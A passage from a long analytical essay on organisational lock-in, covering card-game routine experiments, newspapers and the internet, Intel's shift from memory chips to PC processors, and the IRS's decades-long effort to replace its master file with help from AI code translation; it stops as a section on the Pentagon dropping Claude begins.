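The game's six cards are the two, three and four of hearts and clubs. Each of the two players holds one card. One card lies face up in the target position, another face up below it, and two lie face down. The players must get the two of hearts into the target position. On each turn, a player either passes or swaps the card in hand for one on the board. One player, the Colorkeeper, may swap with the target only if the two cards have the same suit, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if they have the same number. They can't talk or see each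 other's card, and every move costs them money.

If the target starts as the four of clubs, there are two ways to finish:

- In the 422 routine, the Colorkeeper plays the two of clubs, and the Numberkeeper then replaces it with the two of hearts.
- In the 442 routine, the Numberkeeper plays the four of hearts, and the Colorkeeper then replaces it with the two of hearts.

In *Cognitive traps in individual and organizational behavior*, Bonini and Egidi describe an experiment in which thirty pairs of players began with 15 hands that were easier to solve with the 422 routine, and another thirty pairs began with 15 that were easier with the 442 routine. All sixty pairs then played the same 27 hands, on which neither routine had an advantage. Each group kept using its original routine more often than the other group did.

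This result shows that early experience shaped later behaviour, but not that it did harm. Ten of the sixty pairs used a single routine throughout the 27 hands, and they did better than the pairs that used both, which is a coordination effect on a very small scale. If the Colorkeeper puts down the four of hearts and picks up the two of clubs, a partner who knows both routines cannot tell whether the Colorkeeper wants to play the two of clubs or is offering the four of hearts, while a partner who uses only one routine knows at once.

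Bonini and Egidi then ran a version that included hands where the familiar routine led to a dead end. They trained 27 pairs on each routine and later dealt these hands without warning. In one of them, the two of clubs lay face up, the Numberkeeper already held the two of hearts, and the target was a heart. A Colorkeeper used to 422 would pick up the two of clubs as usual, but it could not go on a heart. The Numberkeeper would hold on to the two of hearts, which the Colorkeeper could have played immediately.

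Of the 23 pairs that had learned 422 well, 9 fell into this trap. On a matching hand, 10 of the 21 pairs that had learned 442 well did the same. So a little under half of the well-trained pairs followed their routine into the trap. The evidence would be stronger if Bonini and Egidi also reported how often pairs with the opposite training made the same moves. The penalty was also mild, since a trapped pair could still finish the hand by undoing some of its moves.

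Egidi also had people play both roles alone, and they too kept to the routine they had learned first, which coordination with a partner cannot explain. Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022), in *Target-the-Two*, had 480 people play the solo game on tablets for up to 25 minutes at a music festival in southern Italy. The first 16 hands favoured one routine, and the next 16 were random, so about half of them favoured the other. Among players who got past the first 16 hands, 19 per cent of those trained on 422 and 35 per cent of those trained on 442 used the old routine in at least three-quarters of the later hands they completed. Players gave up 442 less readily, and it was also the harder routine to learn, as fewer people had mastered it.

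Players who had not mastered the game did better if they stayed with one routine. Among those who had, the ones who varied their approach were slower but needed fewer moves. Only about one player in ten mastered the game, so the finding about them rests on few people. Attanasi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Garapin and Hollard paid some players for speed and others for using fewer moves. Those paid for speed played more routinely but performed no better. A company that rewards staff only for fast work may likewise get more routine work without better results.

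The players in these experiments formed their habits in minutes, and none had a career, a budget or a machine that depended on 422. The experiments are good evidence about skills but provide little evidence about the other three dimensions. If habits this shallow can lead people into a dead end, the deeper ones in Leonard-Barton's companies plausibly can too, but we can't infer the size of the effect at Ford from its size in a card game.

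### Newspapers that saw the threat

Unlike the card players, who did not know that a trap was coming, newspaper managers could see the internet coming, and many took it seriously. In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert studied how their organisations responded and separated two problems that other scholars had treated as one. Resource rigidity is a failure to change what an organisation invests in. Routine rigidity is a failure to change the processes that use those investments.

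Gilbert found that a strong sense of threat reduced resource rigidity but made routine rigidity worse. Alarm led newspapers to invest in online publishing, but it also led senior managers to make more decisions themselves, allow less experimentation and rely more on what the organisation already had. The newspapers therefore used their old routines for producing a daily paper to develop their online services, and often produced a website that closely resembled the printed edition. They risked losing the chance to build a different kind of business online.

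Some newspapers loosened these routines by giving the online business a separate organisation and bringing in outsiders, who were more likely to see the internet as an opportunity. This resembles isolation in Leonard-Barton's study. However, Gilbert's evidence is observational and comes from a single industry. The newspapers with the most rigid routines may also have had the most to fear.

Even so, the study casts serious doubt on the idea that early warning is enough. In the earlier example of a competency trap, an organisation that recognises the promise of method B still has to accept poor results while its people practise, and managers who fear for the company's survival may be the least willing to do that. They can approve B's budget quickly and then insist on running it by the rules that suited A.

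### What an AI-run operation would keep

Leonard-Barton studied companies run by people, so applying her four dimensions to an operation that has delegated most of its work to AI takes some guesswork. The insurer introduced earlier, which uses an AI system to handle its claims, is a convenient example.

Its technical systems would remain and probably grow, because staff would connect the AI to policy records, payment software and fraud checks, and each connection would be another operating commitment. Its management systems would also remain, as limits on what the AI may pay without approval and as targets for speed or cost. People would still have to choose those limits, and might later forget why they chose them.

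The insurer is more likely to shed skills than anything else, and its employees would need those skills to judge whether a different way of handling claims would be better. The insurer could buy a more capable model and still have nobody who can say what a good decision looks like in an unusual case.

Values are the hardest to locate in such an operation. An AI system has no professional standing to protect, and the insurer can change its written instructions in minutes, so the operation might be easier to redirect than a department of proud engineers. But the insurer's values would also be embedded, less obviously, in the past decisions it supplies as examples and the results it chooses to measure. If those examples come from years of settling simple claims quickly, the system may keep prioritizing speed after the instructions change. The insurer could easily delete the examples, but only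 if someone there still knew enough about claims to recognize them as the problem.

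## Intel's exit from memory chips and its dependence on the personal computer

The measure an organisation uses for routine decisions can redirect the whole business, sometimes for the better. In the early 1980s, Intel's production planners gave factory capacity to whichever chips earned the most. This moved the company out of memory chips, its original business, before its executives had decided to leave. Over the following decade, the executives set and enforced a clear strategy, and Intel came to depend so heavily on the personal computer that it struggled to do anything else.

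Robert Burgelman, a strategy professor at Stanford, studied both episodes from inside Intel. In an interview, Metacast's *Robert Burgelman on Strategy Making Intel and Resource Allocation* (2025), he recalls that he was persuaded to start by a 1988 remark from Andy Grove, then Intel's chief executive, that middle managers' technical decisions had "limited the decision space of top management". Burgelman later taught and wrote with Grove for years, which gave him unusual access but also means that much of the evidence comes from a single company and one of its leaders.

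### A hundred wafers at a time

Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968, and it soon created and led the market for DRAMs, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. The Innovation Show's *Past success can breed complacency and constrain future innovation* puts Intel's share of that market at almost 83 per cent in 1974 and just over 1 per cent in 1984. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 1996) says the share had fallen to 2 or 3 per cent, which would still have left Intel with almost no influence on the market.

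Competitors caused most of this decline. In *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (2019), the historian Christophe Lécuyer shows how far Intel's factories had fallen behind. By mid-1984, Intel had doubled the share of chips on its production lines that worked, to about half. Intel engineers who visited Japanese plants from late 1983 found that about 90 per cent of the chips made there worked, and that they cost much less to make.

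As memory prices fell, Intel's planners followed a rule of maximising the margin per wafer. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. In simplified form:

margin per wafer = (working chips × price per chip) − cost of making the wafer

As an invented example, suppose a wafer of memory chips costs $500 to make and yields 200 working chips that sell for $4 each, for a margin of $300. A wafer of microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, costs $600 and yields only 50 working chips, but they sell for $30 each, for a margin of $900. A planner comparing these margins would give the next batch to microprocessors without needing an opinion about Intel's future. If the price of a memory chip drops to $2, the memory wafer loses $100, and the planner has even more reason to choose microprocessors.

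In a lecture that Metacast plays during the interview, Grove describes planners moving production a hundred wafers at a time, with no announcement. Each move was an operating commitment that gave the factories more practice with microprocessors and less with memory. This should have widened the gap in margins, although nobody seems to have measured the effect separately at Intel.

Senior executives had approved the principle that the planners followed. According to Lécuyer, Intel's heads of manufacturing decided around late 1983, with Moore's and Grove's support, to reserve capacity for the most advanced and profitable chips. They looked to Japanese companies to make the oldest ones. The executives apparently did not foresee how this policy would affect the company.

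### What remained to be decided

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Intel holds almost 83 per cent of the DRAM market |
| Late 1983 | Manufacturing heads reserve capacity for the most profitable chips |
| 1984 | DRAMs make up 5 per cent of Intel's sales and lose money |
| November 1984 | Moore and Grove decide not to produce the next DRAM chip |
| October 1985 | Grove tells staff in Oregon that Intel is now a microprocessor company |
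| Late 1985 | Intel announces that it will stop supplying DRAMs |

In November 1984, Moore and Grove could still have put the new memory chip into production, since their engineers had already designed it, but they could not have made Intel a leading memory company again at any reasonable cost. They would have had to build new factories or take capacity from more profitable chips, which Intel had been unable to make fast enough during the boom of 1983 and early 1984. Either way, Intel would have sold memory at a loss against companies with far better production lines.

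Lécuyer and Burgelman disagree about who decided to leave the memory business. Burgelman argues that middle managers had in effect made that choice in 1983 and 1984, and that Moore and Grove endorsed it afterwards. Lécuyer credits Moore and Grove. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Moore and Grove did use their authority to stop the new chip, but the business they closed was by then a small part of the company.

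Grove misremembered when Intel decided to leave the memory business. Burgelman's first teaching case on the exit opened in October 1985. For a second case, he interviewed people further down the organisation, who said the company had made the decision in November 1984. Grove objected, but he looked into it and telephoned two days later to concede. "I had forgotten how difficult this decision was," he said. The episode is a reason not to rely on executives' recollections of when they knew something.

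Intel had been warned about Japanese competition early enough to respond. Its sales staff in Japan reported that customers were treating them with less respect, and Grove admits that management ignored these reports. The manager of the Tokyo office kept telling colleagues that Japanese factories had higher yields. "Nobody believed him, including me," Eugene Flath, the head of component production, later said. Executives at nearby National Semiconductor had recognised the Japanese threat as early as 1977.

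Pride in the original business probably delayed the response. In a memoir passage quoted by Commoncog, Grove recalls that ten years into the business, Intel "still stood for memories". One manager compared leaving DRAMs to Ford giving up cars. In Leonard-Barton's terms, Intel's values changed after its technical systems, as her ranking would predict. Burgelman and Grove call the resulting gap between what a company does and what its leaders say it does "strategic dissonance". Intel's executives still described it as a memory company when its factories were making microprocessors.

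### When drift helps

Sydow and colleagues cite Intel's exit from memory chips as a case of a path that dissolved by accident. "Accident" fairly describes the result, since no planner set out to end the memory business. It describes the rule for allocating capacity less well, because executives wanted capacity to go where it earned most, and the planners allocated it that way.

Intel's exit still shows that unnoticed drift does not always leave an organisation with fewer options. The planners' decisions that closed off memory chips also built up microprocessors. Grove said that Intel had to close far fewer factories than it would have if its planners had waited for instructions. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, adds that the decision to leave was easier because microprocessors were already profitable and growing.

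The benefit was limited, though. Most American chipmakers left the DRAM market in 1985, so Intel would probably have left anyway. The shift also didn't protect Intel from the crisis that followed. Starting in late 1984, Japanese companies cut the price of EPROMs, another kind of memory chip and Intel's most profitable product line, by 90 per cent in nine months. Intel's sales fell from $1.62 billion in 1984 to $1.26 billion in 1986, and it laid off nearly 5,000 workers and closed eight plants. Lécuyer attributes the recovery to several things besides the exit, including a trade case against Japanese companies, a refusal to let other firms make Intel's new 386 processor, and a thorough reform of its factories.

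Burgelman acknowledged that Intel may have been lucky. For example, its plants were at first fairly easy to convert from one kind of chip to another. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* describes a computer simulation built to find out which circumstances mattered. In the main scenario, a firm has $83 million of assets in an old business that is about to decline, $17 million in a new one and $25 million in reserve. The new business loses money for about three years and becomes more profitable than the old one after about four.

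The modelled firm survived when it allotted its regular budget purely by profitability and put 30 per cent of its spare funds into the new business. It failed at 80 per cent because early losses drained its funds, and at 1 per cent because the new business was still too small when the old one collapsed. It also failed if it reserved 40 per cent of its regular budget for the old business to follow the official strategy.

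In these runs, the margin rule appears necessary but not sufficient, because the new business also needs funding until it can win on margin. The model can't confirm Burgelman's explanation, since it only restates that explanation in equations. Its results are also very sensitive to the starting point. With $85 million in the old business and $15 million in the new one, the firm always adapted. With $80 million and $20 million, it needed an implausibly large reserve to adapt. Real managers don't know their position that precisely and, unlike the modeller, don't know that the new business will eventually become profitable.

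### Success with one customer industry

Grove ran Intel from 1987 to 1998. According to The Innovation Show, annual revenue grew about 27 per cent a year, from $1.9 billion to more than $26 billion. He achieved this growth by concentrating the company on processors for personal computers.

Burgelman describes the change in terms of two kinds of project. Managers begin "induced" projects because they fit the official strategy. "Autonomous" projects come from people lower down who see an opportunity outside that strategy, and top management decides later whether to adopt them. According to his book *Strategy Is Destiny*, early Intel had many projects of both kinds competing for resources, but under Grove most of the company worked on a plan set at the top. Burgelman regards this as a rare case of a leader aligning a large organisation with a strategy.

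Burgelman calls what followed coevolutionary lock-in, in which a company and its market adapt to each other until how the company makes strategy is tied to that market. PC makers designed their machines around Intel's processors, and software companies wrote programs for them. Buyers who wanted those programs bought more of the same machines, and their money paid for Intel's next processors and factories. This is the complementarity effect from Sydow and colleagues' list, extended across several industries. Intel also had unusual influence over its partners. According to Fast Company's *The secret history of how Intel ran the tech industry*, Intel determined what a PC was in the 1990s and even how it was marketed.

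Intel's success in PC processors also changed which of its projects could get money and staff. Burgelman says that to understand a company's culture, he needs to know only who gets the money and who gets promoted. At Intel in the 1990s, money and promotions went mainly to people working on PC processors. Burgelman judged that by the end of Grove's tenure, the company's ability to manage autonomous projects "had withered". This was a form of lock-in that developed while Intel's results were excellent. He later related the idea to path dependence in *Strategic Consequences of Co-evolutionary Lock-In* (2008).

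### Four ventures

Burgelman followed four new businesses at Intel through this period, and their results differed.

- Chipsets, the supporting chips that connect a processor to the rest of the computer, became a lasting business. They made it easier for PC makers to use Intel's newest processors, so they helped the core business directly.
- ProShare was a videoconferencing system for PCs. It did not become a lasting business.
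- Hood River was an attempt to put a PC in the living room. Burgelman and Graham (1991), in *Intel Corporation, The Hood River Project (A)*, describe a team that had to define a new market and find partners while competing inside Intel for money and people. It also failed to establish itself.
- Networking survived in part. Intel still makes the components that connect computers to networks, but other companies came to dominate the larger equipment that links those networks together.

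Burgelman uses ProShare, Hood River and networking to illustrate the inertia that came with Intel's success. Stanford GSB's *Strategy Is Destiny* page calls it a paradox that a superbly run process in the core business made it hard for internal entrepreneurs to extend the company's reach. But these ventures are a small sample, and most corporate ventures fail at any company. Showing that lock-in held these ventures back would require knowing how similar projects did at companies without such a profitable core business.

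The ventures were also tied to the PC. Chipsets went into PCs, ProShare ran on them, Hood River was itself a PC, and much of the networking business connected them. Even when Intel's employees looked for something new, they mostly looked for another use for the PC. If lock-in was at work here, it affected what employees thought of proposing as well as what executives approved.

Intel's executives saw the problem. Burgelman (1994), in *Intel Corporation (E) New Directions for 1990's*, describes them preparing the plan for 1994 and asking which new markets deserved Intel's money and attention. They also considered entering new markets through acquisitions. Avram Miller, an executive who worked on acquisitions, recalls in *Two Thirds Done* that Intel thought the networking company Cisco was too expensive, and that Grove dismissed its competitor 3Com as too badly run. In his memoir, Miller writes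 that Grove "got stuck, and Intel got stuck along with him". Miller was close to the decisions, but he is not a neutral source because he had wanted Intel to expand into communications.

### Why the results were opposite

Intel got out of memory chips through decisions its strategists did not see, then became dependent on the PC under a strategy led firmly from the top. At first glance, this suggests that the company did better without strategic direction than with it.

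Profit margins explain much of this. When memory chips were losing money, planners who followed margins would have moved away from the established business. In the 1990s the established business, microprocessors, had the best margins in the company, so planners using the same rule would have chosen it every time. In the invented example, a microprocessor wafer earns $900. A wafer of chips for a new kind of device might earn $200 at first and $1,500 five years later, but a planner who compares only current margins will never choose to make it.

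On this reading, which business the decisions favoured matters more than whether they came from below or above. Even with complete freedom, planners in the 1990s who kept the old rule would probably still have produced a PC company. This is an inference from how the rule works, since nobody has published a comparison of Intel's wafer margins across the two periods.

Burgelman and Grove (2007), in *Let Chaos Reign, Then Rein in Chaos*, argue instead that companies last by going through repeated cycles, in which leaders first let many projects compete and then concentrate on the winners. Intel's experience fits this well, perhaps because the idea grew out of it. But it is hard to know when to loosen a strategy. Intel would have been foolish to do so in 1990, when its strategy was about to multiply revenue several times over, and the right year to start is obvious only in retrospect. Ghemawat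 would add that the concentration was itself the source of Intel's advantage, so a more flexible Intel might have been much smaller.

Another difference between the two episodes is that a monthly chart of wafers by product would have shown Moore and Grove that Intel was leaving memory, while no comparable chart exists for businesses that a company never started.

### Intel in 2025 and 2026

Intel had not prepared for the smartphone market. According to The Innovation Show, Intel turned down the chance to supply the processor for the first iPhone because it did not expect the phone to sell in large numbers. By the mid-2010s, it was a minor supplier of chips for mobile devices, most of which used the rival ARM architecture.

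On August 22, 2025, President Trump announced that the US government had acquired 10 per cent of Intel. Fast Company called the deal ignominious for a company that had once set the terms for its industry. The deal was partly political, so it is an imperfect measure of Intel's weakness. Intel still held much of the PC market it depended on. In mid-2026, the reference site EncycloReader listed it among the world's largest chipmakers by revenue and as the supplier of processors to most computer manufacturers.

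Lock-in is a good explanation for why Intel missed the smartphone business, but not the only one. Intel's executives also made a bad sales forecast, and a company with no PC business could have made the same mistake. Craig Barrett, who had succeeded Grove as chief executive years earlier, began looking for growth beyond microprocessors almost at once, so by then the company knew about its dependence and was trying to reduce it.

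Manufacturing delays explain Intel's losses within its own markets better than dependence on the PC does. Its 10-nanometre production process, planned for the mid-2010s, did not reach high volume until 2019. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC moved ahead, and AMD, which used TSMC's factories, took customers from Intel in PCs and servers. Dependence on the PC cannot directly account for the delays, because a company that cared only about PC processors had good reason to keep making them well. Intel had also fallen behind in manufacturing in the early 1980s, before it depended on the PC.

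The two causes may be connected. Chipmakers get better at manufacturing with practice, and TSMC got an enormous amount of it from making phone chips. If so, Intel's absence from phones slowed its learning in manufacturing, the skill its PC business needed most. The argument is plausible, but separating this effect from ordinary engineering mistakes would take detailed production data from both companies.

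Microsoft had also depended on the personal computer. Fortune (2024) compares the two companies' histories, placing Microsoft at the forefront of AI and presenting Intel as the example of what went wrong. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft had no chip factories to convert, but it does suggest that a company as closely tied to the PC as Intel was could move beyond it.

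## The US tax agency's master file and whether AI makes old systems easier to leave

Unlike Intel's executives, who noticed late that their company had changed course, officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, noticed their problem early. They set out to replace their main computer system in 1968, about six years after it went into use, but the agency still depends on it. IRS leaders now argue that generative AI has changed the situation, because language models can translate old programs that few people understand. Auditors have followed the system and its intended replacements for decades, so this argument is easier to test at the IRS than at most organisations.

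### What the master file does

The Individual Master File holds the official record of each individual taxpayer's account. Its core programs post returns and payments to the account and determine what the person owes or is owed. Other systems use the results to issue refunds and notices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) that virtually every other IRS system depends on the file's output, directly or indirectly.

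According to FCW (2016), the file dates from 1962. Programmers wrote its core in assembly language and other parts in COBOL, a business language of about the same age. Each line of assembly is one small instruction for a particular kind of computer, such as copying a number from one place in memory to another. A tax rule that fits in a few lines of a modern language can take dozens of lines of assembly, and programmers can write them without recording which rule they carry out.

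The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) counted about 961,000 lines in the file. According to TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Making Progress* (2020), even assembly programmers can need years to become proficient in the file's logic.

### A patch for every filing season

Congress changes tax law often, and the IRS has to update its programs before people begin filing. In any single year, changing the old file makes sense because returns will arrive in January and a replacement would take years to build. But each change is an operating commitment, because a later replacement will have to reproduce it.

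The number of situations to reproduce can grow faster than the number of rules. Ten rules that may or may not apply to a taxpayer allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh doubles that to 2,048. Most combinations never occur or make no difference, but somebody has to work out which ones matter. Meanwhile, the IRS's programmers get more practice with the old code, and the agency's other systems come to rely on output in the old format. These are the learning and complementarity effects that Sydow and colleagues describe.

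The 2017 tax law required unusually wide and deep changes to the master file while the IRS was already working to replace it. The team rewriting the core programs in Java, a modern language, had to make matching changes to the new code, which TIGTA reports added five months to the schedule. During the pandemic, the IRS moved staff from the replacement to urgent work. GAO's *Cost and Schedule Performance of Selected IRS Investments* (2021) puts the resulting delay at seven months.

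A new law can make the master file more expensive to replace by changing what the replacement must do and by occupying the people who could build it. Nobody has measured how much sixty years of such changes have added to that cost.

### Replacements that failed or slipped

| Project | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign begun in 1968 | Rebuild the entire tax processing system | Abandoned in 1978 |
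| Tax Systems Modernization, begun in 1989 | Possibly more than $8 billion | At "serious risk" by 1995 |
| Customer Account Data Engine (CADE) | $66 million, ready by late 2001 | Stopped in 2009 |
| CADE 2, begun in 2009 | Retire the file in January 2014, with about $377 million for development | $1.47 billion spent on development by September 2020, with the file still in use |

The first project ended because the IRS could not reassure Congress about its cost and the security of taxpayers' data, according to GAO's *IRS' Modernization Challenge* (1990). GAO (1996) blamed the troubles of the third decade on pervasive management and technical weaknesses. FCW reports that the IRS admitted in 1997 to wasting $4 billion on modernisation.

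Unsteady funding also contributed to the failures. *The IRS Technology Modernization Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) shows that the annual appropriation for modernisation fell from $406 million in 2002 to $203 million in 2005, and later to $110 million in 2018. These causes explain the individual failures better than path dependence does, but the yearly patches help explain why each new attempt was a larger job than the last.

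In the first phase of CADE 2, finished in 2014, the IRS began to process returns daily instead of weekly and could pay refunds faster. It did this by modifying the old file, so the replacement programme's first visible success made the old system more useful.

The second phase slipped by nine years. The IRS revised the programme's cost, schedule or scope seven times between 2016 and 2019. In 2019, it gave up on retiring the file through CADE 2 and aimed to modernise only parts of it. In 2021, it announced a separate plan to retire the file by 2030. It then suspended two projects essential to that plan and moved the staff elsewhere, which left the date unknown, according to GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements*. By September 2024, the IRS had spent $2 billion and was aiming for 2028. In March 2025, it told GAO that it had paused all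 its modernisation programmes.

### The option the IRS lost

The IRS has long wanted its staff to see everything about a taxpayer in one place, so that someone who calls about a missing refund could get an answer from the first person they reach. John Koskinen, a former commissioner, said in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024) that providing this single view "without changing the master file turns out to be very difficult". The IRS began work on a single case management system in 2015 and had spent $634 million on it by September 2024 without finishing it. The agency also said a modern system would let it respond quickly to new laws, deal with taxpayers in real time and detect fraud sooner.

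IRS leaders knew all along that the master file was a problem, but they knew much less about how expensive it had become to leave. In 2019 and 2020, the file met every operational target the IRS had set for it, but those targets covered things such as crashes, coding errors and scheduled availability, not the difficulty of replacing the system. GAO also criticised the IRS for leaving the replacement's progress and problems out of its yearly analysis of the file, so anyone who relied on those reports would have thought the system was healthy.

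Tax Notes' *IRS Properly Monitoring Code Conversion Project, TIGTA Says* (2020), which reprints the inspector general's audit, reports that the replacement project's managers admitted they did not know how much work the core programs would take when they first estimated it in 2017. The team then missed its speed targets in seven consecutive ten-week work periods.

### An automatic translator that came too early

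The IRS tried to automate the work before language models could help. In 2014, it began building a tool that looked for patterns in the assembly code and converted each one into Java. To check the translation, the tool compared the output of the two versions byte for byte.

Three reviews between 2015 and 2017 found other faults. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, concluded that the tool copied the old program's structure into Java and produced needlessly complex, unmaintainable code. It also found that the translation did not adequately capture the original's tax rules. IRS developers reported that the Java was more complicated than the original assembly code, and that programmers would still have to learn how the old mainframe worked. In September 2017, the IRS decided not to use the translated code in production.

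The translation still had some use as reference material. Teams of programmers now started from real situations, such as a payment or an adjustment, worked out what the old code did in each, and wrote new Java for it. TIGTA looked for comparable conversions and found one company that had successfully moved assembly code to Java, but its program had only 10,000 lines, compared with 146,000 active lines in the IRS's two core programs.

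### What language models do better

In Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is evaluating its tech investments and modernization* (2025), a senior IRS technology executive said the agency could now use generative AI to extract the logic from its old code and so attempt "true modernization", instead of merely reducing the risk of running out of people who knew the old languages. Michael Faulkender, who was acting commissioner for part of 2025, offered a similar view in The Tax Adviser's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*. He joked that the IRS had been five years away from modernization for 35 years, but still set 2028 as the target.

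A programmer can give a language model a section of old code and ask for code in a new language that behaves the same way, or for an explanation in plain English. The model can name variables sensibly, add comments and reorganise the logic, whereas the IRS's earlier tool mostly matched patterns. *SEDCoT* (2026), a study of translation from COBOL to C, argues that readability can matter more than simple correctness when people will have to maintain the result. The IRS's translator failed because its output was hard to read, so there is good reason to expect language models to do better.

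AI models also make mistakes when translating COBOL. They were trained on relatively little of it, because companies and governments publish far less COBOL than code in newer languages. COBOL also handles decimal numbers in ways that modern languages do not. Suppose an old program calculates 5 per cent of $112.37, which is $5.6185, and stores the result in a field with two decimal places. COBOL drops the extra digits unless the programmer tells it to round, so the answer is $5.61. A translation that rounds gives $5.62. The translated code looks reasonable, but its output is a cent off on many accounts.

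Researchers have therefore combined models with automatic checks. *SEDCoT* uses symbolic execution, which works out which inputs would send a program down each of its branches, so that a tool can test branches that ordinary examples might miss. In *IRONPROOF* (2026), a model translates COBOL into Python, and a logic solver then searches for an input on which the two versions would give different answers. Its author has a financial interest in the system, but the approach is sensible because the solver checks the translation without relying on the model's own evaluation of it.

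IBM sells an AI tool that converts COBOL to Java. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025), which describes how the company evaluates the tool, acknowledges that proving two programs equivalent is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every possible pair. A procedure can still succeed for many particular pairs, and a large system can be divided into smaller pieces that are easier to check.

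*COBOL-Coder* (2026) reports that models adapted to COBOL substantially outperformed general-purpose models at translating between COBOL and Java. Experienced COBOL developers found the adapted models more reliable, especially for migration work, but said that people still had to supervise them and supply knowledge of the wider system.

All four of these studies concern COBOL, but the hardest parts of the master file are written in assembly. COBOL was designed to be readable, and programmers name the quantities they calculate in it. The studies' results may therefore overstate how easily a model could recover tax rules from the master file, although newer models could narrow the difference between the two languages.

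### Making the new system match the old one

The Java engine for the two core programs shows how much work remains after new code is written. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024) explains that the new engine had to produce the same outputs as the old programs. Testers ran large volumes of tax data through both and sorted the differences into three groups: errors in the Java, differences caused by faulty logic or inconsistent data in the old file, and differences the IRS could accept as long as they did no harm in the systems that received the output.

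Sorting these differences takes more than reading code. Suppose the old program waives a penalty for accounts with a certain code, and nobody remembers why. A language model can find the rule and describe it accurately, but it cannot determine from the program alone whether Congress required the waiver, a court ordered it, or a programmer added it by mistake. The model could search old statutes and memos for the reason, if the IRS kept them, but an official with authority over tax policy would still have to decide whether the new system should keep the waiver.

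The new engine was also too slow at one point, taking 4.6 hours to finish work that had to be done in three. The team solved this by giving it four sections of the mainframe instead of two. The fix was simple, but they could find it only by running the engine at full scale.

The next stage was parallel operations, in which the IRS runs the old and new systems side by side on live work. The team was supposed to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before starting this stage, but could not. In November 2023, the chief information officer allowed the team to start in April 2024 anyway and fix defects along the way. An internal briefing warned that the new engine would take over without having run alongside the old one during a peak filing season. It also warned that the two would compete for mainframe capacity and that staff would have to maintain the old file in case they needed to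 go back to it.

The IRS then closed the official record of this schedule risk, which removed the risk from the quarterly report that informs Congress. TIGTA objected because the problem remained. Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) reports that the IRS eventually postponed the switch until after the 2025 filing season, at a cost of up to $70 million.

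### What AI has achieved at the IRS so far

The new engine went into production in mid-2025 and has run consistently since, according to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. This is the agency's greatest success in replacing part of the master file, and it came after the announced pause, which evidently did not stop all the work. Generative AI can't account for much of this success, because the project began in 2016 and programmers had been finding and fixing defects in the new code since at least early 2023.

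AI's documented contribution is smaller. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS converted to Java several of the assembly programs that handle transactions before they reach the core of the file, and put the new versions into production. It used AI tools to improve the Java code's performance. The plan does not credit AI with the conversion itself or state how much time it saved. The IRS still aims to finish converting these early programs in 2026 and 2027.

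The budget does not show a clear saving either. The IRS spent about $194 million on developing its tax account systems in 2025 and expects to spend $195 million in 2027, so officials are not yet planning for a sharp fall in the total. This does not mean that AI has failed, because the budget covers more than the master file and the agency may be getting more conversion for the same money.

Moore and DelBene (2025), two House Democrats, wrote to the acting IRS commissioner to ask how the agency was using AI to convert the file's code and what this meant for the accuracy and privacy of taxpayers' data.

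### Which costs fall and which remain

Language models reduce the work of reading old code, documenting it and producing a first translation. They can also write tests and suggest causes when the old and new systems produce different results. Translating the code into a common language would ease a form of method lock-in by making the IRS less dependent on its few remaining assembly programmers. The IRS says that incoming staff increasingly don't know the old languages, and that most employees who do are eligible to retire.

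How much this lowers the total depends on how large a share translation had to begin with:

total saving = translation's share of the cost × the cut in translation cost

The IRS has not published a breakdown of the project's costs, but as a hypothetical example, if translation makes up 40 per cent of the cost and AI reduces that part by 90 per cent, the whole project becomes 36 per cent cheaper. That would be a large saving, but the remaining 64 per cent could still be too much for an agency with unsteady funding. The IRS's schedule gives a rough idea of how much work AI translation would leave. The Java project took about nine years from charter to production, and the team had begun tracking its progress in fixing defects by October 2022. Even if AI had done all the work before then in a single day, the rest would have taken more than two and a half years at its actual pace, though AI could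 have shortened some of that too by fixing defects faster.

Live operation is harder to speed up. Testers can replay last year's returns as often as they like, but a peak filing season with new laws and new kinds of error comes once a year. Until officials trust the new system, the IRS has to pay for both. It also needs people who can judge whether a difference between the two systems' results matters. MeriTalk reports that the agency shrank from over 100,000 employees to just under 75,000 during 2025, and that its IT department lost 31 per cent of its staff. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS made more than 4,000 hires in 2026, but that total headcount barely changed. If the people who left knew why the old rules were there, their departure may have raised one part of the agency's switching cost while AI was lowering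 another.

Expecting better AI can have a similar effect. IRS leaders paused their programmes partly because they hoped to rely more on AI, and Government Executive (2026) found staff still unclear how the agency would do this. Waiting is reasonable if translation will soon be much cheaper. But each year of waiting brings more tax changes and retirements, and the remaining modernisation money runs out in the 2028 fiscal year.

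Translation alone also doesn't solve the strategic problem. The IRS designed the Java engine to take the same inputs and produce the same outputs as the programs it replaced, because this was the safest way to test it. A copy of a batch-processing system still processes returns in batches. To deal with taxpayers in real time, the IRS has to redesign how its systems exchange data and then change the many other programs that expect the old output. It has begun to do this by building services that give other systems direct access to account data, and it completed the first in January 2026. AI can help write that software too, but officials have to choose the new design and fund it through several budgets, which they have not managed to do since 1968.

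## The Pentagon's order to stop using Claude

The IRS could put off replacing its master file for decades because nobody forced it to act. In February 2026, by contrast, President Trump gave the US Defense Department six months to stop using Anthropic's AI model Claude, then the only model of its kind on the department's classified networks. The military had used Claude for about two years at most, but staff had already built enough around it that some resisted the order.

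### How Claude became the only cleared model

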